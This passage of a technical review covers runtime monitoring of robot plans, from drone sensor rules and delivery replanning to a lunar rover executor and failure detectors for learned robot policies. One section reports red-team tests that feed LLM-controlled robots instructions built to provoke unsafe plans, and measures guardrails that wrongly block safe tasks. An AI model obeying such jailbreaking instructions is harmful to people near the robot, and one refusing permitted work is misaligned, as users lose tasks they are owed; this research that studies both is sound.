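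Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure. The robot has not achieved its real goal, but the users cannot tell, because a successful search would produce the same report. The promise "if the assumptions hold, the mission succeeds" is still true, because the assumptions did not hold. As with the sealed soil container, the solution is to collect an observation that differs between the two cases. If the drone recorded its distance from the target point whenever it took a picture, a monitor could mark the search of that region as inconclusive and the drone could fly back.

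### Monitoring streams of measurements

Rules about distances or angles need numerical values as well as true and false facts, so Zudaire and colleagues write them in a stream language. A stream is a sequence of values, one for each moment. Input streams come from the sensors and the flight software, and the designers define output streams with formulas over present and past values.

Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, give a full version of the rule for the camera. From the moment the drone requests a picture until the camera responds, four conditions must hold:

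- The drone is within 1 metre of its target point.
- It is above a minimum height.
- Its roll is less than 0.0523 radians (3 degrees) in either direction.
- Its pitch is less than 3 degrees in either direction.

The rule covers the whole interval because some cameras take several seconds to capture a picture, and the monitor has no exact time for the exposure. If the camera is fixed to the drone, a tilt of 3 degrees at a height of 8 metres moves the centre of the picture by about 0.4 metres, and a tilt of 20 degrees moves it by 2.9 metres.

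Designers can make mistakes in these rules too. In a simplified version that Zudaire and colleagues published earlier, the formula checks only whether the roll is below 0.0523. A roll of 20 degrees to one side would trigger the alarm, but the same roll to the other side would pass because its value is negative. Gorostiaga and colleagues' version corrects this by ignoring the sign, but it lowers the minimum height from 8 to zero, which any flying drone satisfies. A proof that the monitor evaluates its formula correctly would not reveal either problem, because both are in the formula.

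The stream language also limits how much memory the monitor needs. A rule that averages the last three altitude readings has to store only those readings, and one that detects arrival at the wrong place has to store only the current destination. Before take-off, a program can analyse the formulas and calculate how much memory is enough for a flight of any length. Without this limit, a monitor on a small onboard computer could run out of memory halfway through the mission and leave the rest of the flight unchecked.

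Output streams can also contain predictions. For a patrol by a fixed-wing drone, Zudaire and colleagues wrote a monitor that includes a simplified model of the aircraft and the autopilot's steering method. It predicts how close the drone will pass to the centre of its target, and the size of the predicted error determines which fallback the drone uses. Another monitor predicts the arrival time and the length of the flight. The route planner ignores wind, so a large difference from the planned values probably means the wind is blowing the drone off course. The monitor then calculates a speed at which the drone is more likely to follow its route.

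A prediction gives the robot more time to respond, but it adds assumptions. If the simplified aircraft model turns more tightly than the real drone, the monitor may predict that the drone will pass close to its target and raise no alarm, even though the drone will miss.

### Noise, late alarms and false alarms

Sensor readings fluctuate, so Zudaire and colleagues smooth them before comparing them with the limits. Suppose a filter moves its estimate one-fifth of the way towards each new reading, and the limit on roll is 3 degrees. If the drone is level and a single faulty reading shows a roll of 10 degrees, the estimate rises to only 2 degrees and the monitor correctly raises no alarm. If the drone really rolls to 10 degrees and stays there, the estimate reaches 3.6 degrees after two readings and triggers the alarm. But if the drone rolls to 4 degrees, the estimate does not pass 3 degrees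 until the seventh reading, so the monitor would miss a roll that lasted only five readings, even though it could spoil a picture.

Stronger smoothing, or waiting for several bad readings in a row, prevents more false alarms but delays or suppresses more real ones. Suppose a monitor checks for people ten times a second and one check in a thousand raises a false alarm. It will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. If it waits for three bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise about one false alarm every three years. However, the wait adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, which increases the separation required from a walking person by about 0.6 metres in the earlier dry-floor example. Errors are also often not independent. For example, glare from a window may affect every reading for several seconds.

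An accurate alarm can still come too late for the fallback to work. If the exploration robot's radio breaks, the monitor must detect the fault within the first 125 minutes of driving, while the robot still has enough charge to return to S. A failed transmission from T would come too late. Regression lists the working radio as a condition from the start, but somebody still has to schedule a radio test before the robot leaves D.

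### Assumptions missing from every list

All of these methods start from what people have written down. Regression finds the facts that the plan needs according to the planning model, and a stream monitor evaluates the rules that the designers supply. The exploration robot's plan also needs somebody at the control station to receive its data, but the model omits this requirement. The robot could therefore pass every check and record the mission as a success even if nobody received the data.

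Designers can prevent this failure by changing the goal from "data transmitted" to "station has confirmed receipt". The missing condition then becomes part of the plan, and its failure becomes visible because no confirmation arrives. But designers first have to notice that the condition is missing.

Records of past missions may help engineers notice assumptions they have missed. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* presents a method in which a robot tracks how well the assumptions of its decision-making software fit its surroundings and hardware. The robot combines this information with its past experience to estimate whether it will succeed at a task. The method tracks only assumptions that somebody has identified, but if a robot often fails when all of them seem to hold, its engineers have a reason to look for another one.

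## Experiments with planners that use a written model

A proof can establish that a monitor will raise an alarm when a listed assumption fails, but not whether a robot that responds to the alarm does better than one that carries on. Researchers test this by running plans in which something goes wrong, mostly in simulation, where they can repeat a fault many times without breaking anything.

### Delivery robots with uncertain durations

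Cashmore and colleagues tested their rectangular envelopes on a simulated fleet of small robots that assemble and deliver orders. For each order, the robots fetch a part from a shelf, build a base in six steps, mount rings on it and deliver the result before a deadline. They may abandon an order and start another, but disposing of the first takes 10 seconds. The six steps take 120 to 170 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, which makes long overruns common.

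The team generated 100 problems with different deadlines and made between one and five durations uncertain. One executor replanned when a duration fell outside its interval in the envelope. Each of the others allowed every action the same percentage of deviation, from 0 to 60% in steps of 10, and replanned if an action finished too early or too late. In a further test, the team made battery use uncertain instead of the durations. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

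| Uncertain quantity | Envelope | 60% tolerance | 30% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One duration | 92.2% | 78.8% | 58.9% |
| Three durations | 83.2% | 59.4% | 18.8% |
| Five durations | 63.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
| Battery use | 99.2% | 86.8% | 66.4% |

The 60% tolerance was the best fixed tolerance in every test. Cashmore and colleagues attribute the envelope's advantage to early replanning. If the robots detect in time that an order will be late, they can switch to an order with a later deadline.

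Suppose two orders each need 8 minutes of work, and the first is due at minute 9 and the second at minute 15. The first order's first step should take 2 minutes but takes 3 minutes and 10 seconds. The envelope allows 3 minutes for this step because the order has one minute to spare. At minute 3, the robots drop the first order, and they finish the second at 11 minutes and 10 seconds. With a 60% tolerance instead, the step is allowed 3 minutes and 12 seconds, so there is no alarm. The robots finish the first order ten seconds late. If they then start the second, they finish it at 17 minutes and 20 seconds and miss both deadlines.

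A fixed tolerance can also stop a plan that would have worked, as it could for the exploration robot. Avoiding such interruptions appears to have mattered a great deal, judging by the replanning counts. With five uncertain durations, the envelope executor replanned an average of 0.1 times per successful run. Even if that figure was rounded down from 0.15, at least 85% of its successes involved no replanning, so early switching can explain at most 9.5 points of its 18.5-point lead over the 60% tolerance. The rest must come from letting sound plans continue. The executor that allowed no deviation completed none of the runs with uncertain durations.

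The team did not try tolerances above 60%, which weakens the comparison for tasks with five uncertain durations. There, raising the tolerance from 50 to 60% increased success from 27.9 to 44.5%. Another gain of that size would bring success to about 61%, close to the envelope's 63%. With one uncertain duration, the last increase in tolerance added only 3.8 points, so a higher tolerance would be less likely to match the envelope. At some point a higher tolerance must also do harm, because the robots would take too long to notice late orders.

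Success here means that the robots delivered an order on time. A late order is not dangerous, and the simulation did not measure whether the robots endangered anyone. A robot that cut across a busy corridor would count as a success if it met its deadline.

Some recent planners still use a fixed threshold. *UMBRELLA* (2026), a planner for teams of robots, replans when the predicted completion time exceeds the expected time by more than 20%. In one run, the predicted time reached 14.2 seconds, exceeding the limit of 13.7 seconds. The planner searched for an alternative, but the best it found would have taken 16.4 seconds, so the robots kept their old plan.

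Responding to an alarm can also take less work than making a completely new plan. In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024), the planner outputs the reasons for choosing a plan along with the plan. The monitor uses these reasons to direct the robot's sensors and select which part of the plan to repair. It also checks for unexpected changes that make a step unnecessary. In several robot tasks, this approach worked better than standard replanning.

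### Drones that log violations and drones that react to wind

Zudaire and colleagues tested their stream monitors on a real drone, a small Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which searched for a person while avoiding a no-fly zone. They divided the search area into 116 squares, each 4 metres wide. The battery would not have lasted for a much larger area. The monitors ran on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a very small onboard computer, and always used less than 13.4 MB of memory.

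One monitor measured how far the drone strayed into the no-fly zone. Another checked the camera rule's limits on tilt, height and position. The drone flew at 8.5 metres and the minimum was 8, so sinking by more than half a metre violated the height limit. When a condition failed, the program stored all the monitored values so that engineers could see afterwards whether height, tilt or position had caused the failure.

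The monitors ran on cheap hardware and flagged violations without interfering with navigation, but the drone did not react to the alarms in flight. The team also does not report how many alarms were false or missed, which would require comparing the log with the pictures. For example, the researchers could have had the drone photograph a grid painted on the ground, then checked which pictures missed part of a square.

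The reactions to wind took place only in simulation. A fixed-wing aircraft patrolled three places, A, B and C, in an area of more than 400 squares, each 50 metres wide, while the researchers gradually increased the wind. In one mission, the monitors controlled the aircraft's route and speed directly:

- On the second flight from A to B, the monitor predicted that the aircraft would miss its target by more than 100 metres. The software calculated new trajectories until it found one that would reach B.
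- As the aircraft turned between tailwind and headwind, the monitor adjusted its airspeed between 15 and 30 m/s to keep its speed over the ground near 21 m/s.
- This worked quickly on the first visit to C. After the second visit, the wind was too strong, and the aircraft returned to its launch point.

In another mission, the monitors sent their reports to the plan itself, which contained a response to each kind of trouble. When the aircraft could not get from C to A against the wind, it skipped A and flew to B. From there, the predicted flight to C differed too much from the planned route, so the aircraft abandoned the mission and returned. The plan also told the aircraft to try again after a near miss, but it did not need to in the run that the team describes.

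These runs show that alarms can trigger the intended fallbacks in a sensible order, but not how often the fallbacks would work. Zudaire and colleagues describe one run of each mission and do not compare it with a flight without monitors. The simulated wind grew gradually, which gave the monitors time to predict a miss. A sudden gust just before the target might leave no time for a new trajectory.

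### Recovery on a Hello Robot Stretch

Meng and Kress-Gazit tested their method, which relaxes assumptions and finds new skills, on a real Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had to bring a cup to an assembly table when the cup was full and back to a loading table when it was empty. To reach the cup, the robot had to move a tall block out of the way. Three assumptions failed during a single run, and the robot recovered each time.

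| Assumption | What happened | Repair | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stone stays in place | It moved to the spot reserved for the block | Put the block where the stone had been | 16 s |
| A full cup becomes empty only on the assembly table | It became empty on the way there | Drive back to the loading area | 10.7 s |
| The cone stays in place | It moved into the robot's route | Use new routes there and back | 95 s |

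Most of the delay came from the search for new skills. Relaxing the assumption took about half a second, and computing the new strategy took at most 2.6 seconds. Because the search is random, the time it takes varies between runs on the same problem. In another run, the search for a way back with the empty cup took 38 seconds instead of 10.7, although it found a simpler solution with one new skill instead of two.

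People had already divided the workspace into regions and supplied eight skills, the task, the safety rules and the assumptions. A motion-capture system measured the objects' positions, and a person indicated through a keyboard whether the cup was empty, so the robot did not have to detect either with its own sensors. The experiment therefore tests only what happens after the monitor has received correct information. It does not test sensing errors, such as mistaking a shadow for the cone, which might have led the robot to spend a minute and a half looking for an unnecessary way round.

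The timing of the faults also favoured the method. The cone moved into the route while the robot was still in the loading area. The method could not have helped if the cone had moved into the robot's own region.

The search also becomes much slower in larger workspaces. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the search with a method in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a large language model, proposes new skills. A program then checks whether these skills make the task possible under the relaxed assumptions. If they do not, the program describes the error in words and the language model tries again, up to five times.

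The researchers used 12 violations in four settings, including a laundry room and an emergency department patrolled by a swarm of robots. In the original factory setting, the older search averaged 144 seconds and the new method 92. In the three larger settings, the older search never finished within the 3,000-second limit. The team let one search continue for more than five hours, until the computer ran out of memory.

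The new method repaired the specification in 35 of 36 runs, but in only 26 without the checking program's descriptions of errors. The check guards against proposals that sound plausible but would not complete the task or would break a safety rule. For instance, it rejected a skill that would have driven the robot into the region occupied by the cone. However, Meng and colleagues measured whether the program found a valid repair, not whether a robot could carry it out. The 92 seconds is also a long time for a robot to wait in a busy corridor.

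### Finding a cause that the robot cannot see

In the Stretch experiment, the monitor could observe every relevant change. *Explainable Robotic Plan Execution Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Coruhlu, 2021) studies robots that see only part of their surroundings and have to infer what went wrong. Çoruhlu, Erdem and Patoğlu (2022) published the work in a journal under the same title. In the simulated task, some of the robots' arms or wheeled bases break as several two-armed robots set a dinner table.

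In one of the thesis's examples, robot 1 has to bring a knife and robot 2 a spoon, and they can observe only the objects on the table. At the end of the plan, the spoon is there but the knife is missing. Robot 1's base may have failed on the way, or its arm at the shelf or the table. The program looks for the smallest number of broken parts that would explain the observation and prefers parts that break more often.

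Suppose it blames the base. Robot 1 should then be stuck at the shelf with the knife in its hand, so the program sends robot 2 to take the knife from it. But it was the arm that failed, and the knife is still on the shelf. Robot 2 returns with nothing, and the knife is missing again. The program can respond in several ways:

- It can keep its first diagnosis and add to it. It may now blame robot 2's base as well, which leaves no robot able to move and therefore no plan.
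- It can start afresh from the latest observation. It may then blame only robot 2's base and send robot 1, whose arm is broken. The robots may repeat this kind of mistake indefinitely.
- It can revise its diagnosis in the light of both observations. Robot 1's broken arm explains both, so robot 2 fetches the knife from the shelf.

To test how much diagnosis helped, Coruhlu first compared replanning based on revised diagnoses with replanning that ignored the causes of failure. The version without diagnosis had an advantage because it could observe everything. With two broken parts, the robots set the table in 23 of 25 cases with diagnosis and in 20 without it. With three broken parts, they succeeded in 20 cases with diagnosis and 18 without it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

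The effect on replanning was much larger. With two broken parts, the robots replanned an average of 3.5 times with diagnosis and 8.5 times without it. With three broken parts, the averages were 4 with diagnosis and 14 without it. Without a diagnosis, the planner kept assigning work to broken arms. A simple rule, such as avoiding an arm after two failed attempts, might have prevented some of this, but the comparison did not test one.

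A larger test with four robots and 20 objects compared the ways of updating a diagnosis. It used 25 cases for each number of broken parts.

| Broken parts | Tables set, revising | Tables set, starting afresh | Accuracy, revising | Accuracy, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 82% | 59% |
| 4 | 21 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 76% | 46% |
| 6 | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 55% | 23% |

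Accuracy is the number of correctly identified faults divided by the number of actual faults or the number of suspected faults, whichever is larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to starting afresh, because Coruhlu scored the revising method on its final diagnosis but pooled all the diagnoses made by starting afresh, so every wrong guess along the way lowered that method's score. The number of tables set does not have this problem, and by that measure the revising method was also clearly better once four or more parts had failed. Adding to earlier diagnoses worked worst, and with six broken parts it led to a finished table in only one case.

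A robot can reach its goal with a wrong diagnosis if the new plan happens to avoid the broken part. That is good enough for the dinner-table task, but whoever repairs the robots afterwards needs an accurate diagnosis. With six broken parts, even the better method's diagnosis was only about half right.

More observations would reduce the need for such guesses. *DiMuRe* (2026) describes a monitor that checks separate conditions while a robot arm grasps, carries and places an object. It first checks how far the gripper is open, then checks whether the robot is holding the object by comparing the object's movement with that of the arm's tool. In the kitchen, a check like this would reveal the failed pick-up at the shelf before robot 1 drove to the table without the knife.

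Sometimes the planner lacks a fact about the robot's surroundings. In an example from *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, a robot has to take a bowl to the sink, but the bowl is inside a cabinet. If the planner accepts a single reading of the camera image as true, it may repeatedly send the robot to a bowl it cannot see. The proposed system assigns a probability to each possible state and looks for a plan that works in all the likeliest states. Before each action, it checks whether the action would be unsafe in any of those states, and replans if so. In simulated household tasks, the system succeeded more often than a planner that treated each reading as certain.

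### Faults chosen by the researchers

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what could go wrong, and the monitor or planner already had a way to represent it. Cashmore and colleagues varied the durations and battery use that the envelope covered. On the Stretch, the objects that moved were ones the specification assumed would stay still. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) measures how often a plan can continue after a change to the state, but a change can only affect facts in the state description.

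In Coruhlu's experiments, the simulation broke parts at random, but only parts that the plan was going to use. For further tests, the thesis presents a program that generates faults automatically, selecting those that lead to a difference between what the robots expect and what they can observe. This selection makes the tests efficient, since the monitor cannot detect a fault without visible effects. But it also leaves out silent mission failures, which are the hardest to detect and may be the most harmful.

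The success rates therefore describe how well robots handle failures that somebody foresaw, and they depend on how often each failure occurs. Robots that set a table will rarely lose six parts in one evening, so the success rate of 17 in 25 is useful for comparing two methods on the same faults but does not predict how often robots would succeed in a real kitchen.

In a harder test, a second team would choose the faults without seeing the list of assumptions. In the kitchen, they might have a guest pick up the knife from the table before the robots check it. The diagnosis program can attribute a missing knife only to broken parts, so it would report a fault in a robot that had worked correctly, and the next plan would avoid a working arm or base.

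## Experiments with learned planners and policies

All of these robots had a written planning model, so the researchers could look up what a plan relied on. A large language model can also write plans, but it outputs only the steps. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, does not output steps. Neither supplies a list of preconditions that a monitor could check. If a language model sends the hospital delivery robot to wait in a recess, the plan works only if the recess is empty, but the written plan does not show whether the model accounted for this.

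In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) argues that learned policies let robots do more but give weak guarantees about what will happen and why. Quartey's partial remedy is to train skills that predict their own effects. Along with each movement, the network outputs the facts the movement should bring about, such as "the robot is holding the cup", and a monitor can use these predictions to follow the robot's progress. This approach requires training new skills, whereas many researchers leave the model unchanged and take the envelope from another source, such as a record of established facts, written safety rules, the robot's past runs or the designers' own list of assumptions.

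### Checking actions against established facts

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan repairs and deliveries for a simulated rover at a lunar base. In one mission, a power unit has switched itself off and trips again after every reset because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it is also broken. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Pulling one out permanently damages the connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

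The executor keeps a table that lists each fact as true, false or undecided. The table starts with a few facts that people have surveyed, such as where the equipment stands. After that, only measurements can change it. The inventory and the language model's statements have no effect on it. The executor then applies one of two rules to each action that the model proposes:

- If the rover can undo the action, it may go ahead unless the table lists a precondition as false.
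- If the rover cannot undo the action, the table must list every precondition as true.

The rover may therefore drive to a shelf and reach for a spare that is listed in the inventory but not yet seen, because an empty shelf would only waste time. It may not pull out a live module until the permission has arrived. If a precondition of an irreversible action is undecided, the executor looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle it, including requests to Earth that must be sent before a deadline. If no such set exists, the rover stops and reports which action it cannot carry out.

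Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The table is correct at the start and stays correct, because each measurement adds a true value and, after each action, the executor updates the facts that the action could have changed, or marks them as undecided if the measurements are inconclusive. An irreversible action starts only if the table lists all its preconditions as true, so they are true. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the theorem covers any planner.

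It assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that actions change only the facts that the designers have declared as their effects. If the rover nudges a crate off a stand while setting another down next to it, and the designers did not declare this effect, the table still lists the nudged crate as standing there. Some facts, such as whether a unit has power, can change without the rover acting. The designers have to list these, and the rover reads them again just before every action.

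The theorem also covers only the preconditions the designers wrote down, so the executor would not check a temperature limit they had left out.

### What the lunar rover did

The team first ran a simplified simulation in which a search program replaced the language model. They sabotaged some of its plans by moving the irreversible action to the front or deleting the check before it. They also filled the inventory with false entries. In 21,000 trials with perfect sensors, the executor never carried out an irreversible action whose precondition was false. Under a more permissive rule, which allowed every action unless a precondition was listed as false, it did so in 7% of the same trials.

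The team replayed 2,033 trials in which the permissive rule had led to a hazardous action. Most of these errors (1,405) occurred because the rover had never checked the false precondition. In another 616 trials, a check had been inconclusive, and a false inventory entry was responsible in only 12.

The researchers then connected the executor to a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a detailed physical simulation of the rover. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor held back all 23. In 36 runs under the permissive rule, 21 such actions went ahead. Eight of these were hazardous, including six in runs with inserted proposals. Six of the eight hazardous actions placed cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo fell to the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

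Checking takes time, as the results for nine of the harder missions show:

| Preconditions the rover must verify | Successful runs | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Those of every action | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s |
| Those of irreversible actions only | 25 of 27 | 991 s |
| None | 24 of 27 | 801 s |

The check before an irreversible action was usually a 5.7-second look at a serial number. But in one delivery the rover had already picked up the cargo, and it needed an empty gripper to read the label. Putting the cargo down, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. The mission times exclude the language model's computing time, because the researchers stopped the clock during each call. In a typical run, these calls took another 12 minutes. If a unit overheated again 30 seconds after a reset, the rover would have time for only one or two calls.

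With the language model, the rover completed 20 of 21 runs involving faults that nobody had written a procedure for. Two conventional systems that relied on prewritten procedures completed none. After engineers extended those procedures, however, one system solved four of the six single-fault missions and the other solved all six.

The simulated sensors did not fully satisfy the first premise, since 40 of 5,537 measured values (0.7%) were wrong. To test how much this mattered, the team added random errors to the simplified simulation. Hazardous actions occurred in none of 5,000 trials at error rates of up to 2%, in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. The added errors were independent of each other, whereas on the Moon a low sun might cast the same misleading shadow in every picture.

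The label "reversible" can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues count picking up and putting down an object as reversible because the rover can normally undo both. But the rover dropped an object 10 times in 196 attempts, and in five runs the object ended up where it could not be recovered. The theorem still held, since picking and placing are not listed as irreversible, but the missions failed. Designers who apply this rule need to consider what an action does when it fails as well as when it succeeds.

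In another run, the rover finished its task but could not obtain the evidence needed to confirm this, so it did not report success. This error is the reverse of a silent mission failure and is usually much less harmful.

### Turning safety rules into constraints

A plan can break a safety rule even when every step's preconditions are true. For instance, the hospital robot may be able to park in front of a fire door, even though a rule forbids it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a program that checks a language model's plans against safety rules written in plain English.

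RoboGuard uses a second language model, which does not receive the user's instructions, to translate the rules into temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or never. The model uses the robot's current map to make the rules specific. If the map shows a fire door beside recess 3, the rule "do not block emergency exits" could become "never go to recess 3". A conventional program then steps through the proposed plan to check it against the formula. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program substitutes a plan that does.

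The team tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, using instructions designed to make the planner behave dangerously. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans. The 92.3% figure comes from a deliberate worst case, so it does not measure how often a language model would write an unsafe plan by mistake.

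Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formula. But a language model writes the formula, and if it overlooks the fire door, a plan to park in recess 3 passes the check. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) traces every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in its experiments to an incorrect formula. The paper's alternative method wrongly refused none of 40 safe instructions, but with so small a sample the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 7%.

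Other checkers block far more safe plans. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured false alarms for guardrails that use a trained model to judge danger. When checking plans for safe tasks, Llama Guard raised a false alarm in 18.4% of cases and EMBGuard in 26.8%. At the earlier perception stage, the rates were 2.7% and 18.1%. One likely reason is that single steps look riskier out of context, as "pick up the knife" does if the reader doesn't know that the robot is making a salad.

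These false alarms made the robot less useful. It completed 61.9% of the safe tasks without a guardrail and 45.2% with EMBGuard checking its plans. Also giving EMBGuard a camera image raised the completion rate to 50.7%, but the image seems to have weakened the signs of danger that EMBGuard needs to catch harmful instructions.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, object that formal constraints cover only the hazards an engineer thought to check for. In their system, SafeGate, a language model searches each command for hazards arising from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot serves. A conventional program then matches each hazard to a human-written template and authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. For example, if someone tells the robot to take hot coffee to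 their daughter, it may need to ask how old she is.

If none of the engineers' templates fits a hazard, the robot has to ask a person to add a new template before it can proceed, but this works only if the language model notices the hazard. Each authorised command receives a "contract", in effect a safety envelope for that command, with conditions that must hold throughout, conditions for particular actions and conditions for stopping. On 230 test commands, SafeGate accepted fewer defective ones than the systems the team compared it with, and it still accepted most of the harmless ones.

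### Predicting failure from a network's signals

A vision-language-action model does not produce a plan that engineers can check against a rule. They can pair the model with a verified controller that takes over near the edge of a safe set, but this controller does not detect that the robot is about to grasp the wrong cup. Researchers therefore look for signs of trouble in the model's commands or internal activity.

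One such sign is inconsistency between successive predictions. Many of these models output a block of future commands, carry out the first few and then compute a new block. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a model that predicts 50 commands and carries out five, so the remaining 45 cover the same period as commands in the new block. If the two blocks disagree strongly, the model may no longer be following a coherent plan. This check cannot be used on a model that outputs one command at a time, and it misses consistent errors, such as a robot reaching smoothly for the wrong cup.

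Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network, called a probe, on the internal signals of two vision-language-action models. At each step, the probe outputs a score for how likely the robot is to fail. The researchers trained it on successful runs and on the part of each failed run before the mistake. If they had included what came after the mistake, the probe might have learned to recognise a cup on the floor instead of a grip about to slip.

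An alarm counted as timely if it came no later than the mistake. The table shows the share of failures for which the probe raised a timely alarm, averaged over all settings at which it raised false alarms in 0 to 40% of successful runs. SAFE is an earlier detector that also uses internal signals.

| Test | Probe, familiar tasks | Probe, unfamiliar tasks | SAFE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
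| Simulation, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Simulation, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

Random alarms, equally frequent in good and bad runs, would score at most 20% on this measure, so the probe on the real robot was only slightly better than chance on unfamiliar tasks. In simulation it was clearly better, but it still missed most failures or detected them too late. Three detectors based on the robot's commands scored between 14% and 22% on new skills.

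The measure does not show how many seconds of warning the robot gets. An alarm in the same step as the mistake counts as timely, and an alarm one step earlier gives only about 0.4 seconds of warning in the simulated tasks. That may be enough time to halt a gripper, but not to call a person. The times of the mistakes are also uncertain, because another AI model, Gemini, estimated them from video.

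The probe also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. This could help the robot choose a response. In one demonstration, when the gripper was about to miss a mushroom, the robot paused, moved its wrist camera towards the mushroom and then grasped it. The team did not measure how often such corrections succeed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that pausing can itself be dangerous, for example when a robot is balancing or holding a heavy load.

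### Setting a threshold from past runs

Many detectors use conformal prediction to set the score that triggers an alarm, based on past runs. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs, and its engineers note the highest score in each. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 values. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and triggering a false alarm.

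Scores may rise during a difficult grasp even when nothing is wrong, so *FailureSpot* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use a threshold that changes during a run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) simplifies the calculation, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) calculates two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. This can catch more failures, but if each score has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%.

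The 5% guarantee requires the 99 old runs and the new runs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The guarantee therefore no longer applies in unfamiliar conditions, when a robot most needs a failure detector. Suppose the robot's owners install new lamps, which change the camera images and raise the scores of good runs. The false-alarm rate might then be 30%, and the calculation would not show it. The scores might also fall, and the detector would then miss more failures.

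A limit on false alarms also does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore look for a threshold that meets targets for both the maximum rate of false alarms and the minimum rate of timely ones, with 90% confidence. If the data support no such threshold, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the targets. This is useful because engineers then know before deployment that the detector is not good enough.

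When the method returned a threshold, it always met both targets on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57 to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21% of tests. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it could return no threshold when the data were too weak.

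Even if both targets are met, most alarms may be false. Suppose a robot fails in one run out of ten, and its detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful runs. In 100 runs, it raises 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones. People who have to respond to each alarm may soon start to ignore them.

### Scoring how well assumptions hold

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues ask designers to write a small program for each assumption behind a decision algorithm to check how well that assumption holds. In one test, a simulated robot has to drive to its charger. Its mapping program assumes, among other things, that the camera image has little noise. Its path planner assumes that nothing else moves, and its controller assumes that the robot drives straight when told to.

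A violated assumption does not stop the robot. Instead, the method uses the results of all the checks to predict whether the robot will finish on time:

predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × scaling factor

To get the scaling factor, the program finds moments in past runs at which the checks gave similar results, and divides the time the robot then took to finish by the time it had planned. Suppose the robot has been driving for 60 seconds, plans to drive for another 100 and has to arrive within 220. At five similar moments in the past, the remaining drive took 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long as planned. The predicted totals are therefore 180, 200, 210, 250 and 300 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so if all five count equally, the estimated chance of arriving on time is 60%. In the actual method, closer matches usually count for more.

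Cao and colleagues tested this on three systems:

- a simulated robot with separate programs for mapping, path planning and control
- a simulated robot in a maze, which uses value iteration, a standard way to calculate the best action in each state
- a real Sawyer robot arm that sorts nine blocks with conventional software for vision and planning

In the first test, runs with more violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. For all three systems, the predictions distinguished well between successes and failures by halfway through the allowed time. In the driving and block tasks, this happened much earlier because a camera showed the whole scene from the start.

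None of the three systems was a learned policy. Some of the checks, such as the one for camera noise, would work just as well with a vision-language-action model. But such a model does not output a planned remaining time, so engineers would have to substitute something like the average length of past runs. They would also have to guess which assumptions the network relies on, since nobody programmed them explicitly.

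The predictions were too optimistic in two tests. When the researchers damaged a wheel more severely than in any of the training runs, the checks detected violations, but the method kept predicting success for a long time because it had no similar runs to draw on. In another test, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The check for moving objects did not work properly, so the prediction based on assumptions stayed optimistic for a minute. When the method instead used checks on the robot's progress, such as the time since it last placed a block, it predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. Progress checks react more slowly to known problems, but they can reveal problems missing from the list of assumptions.

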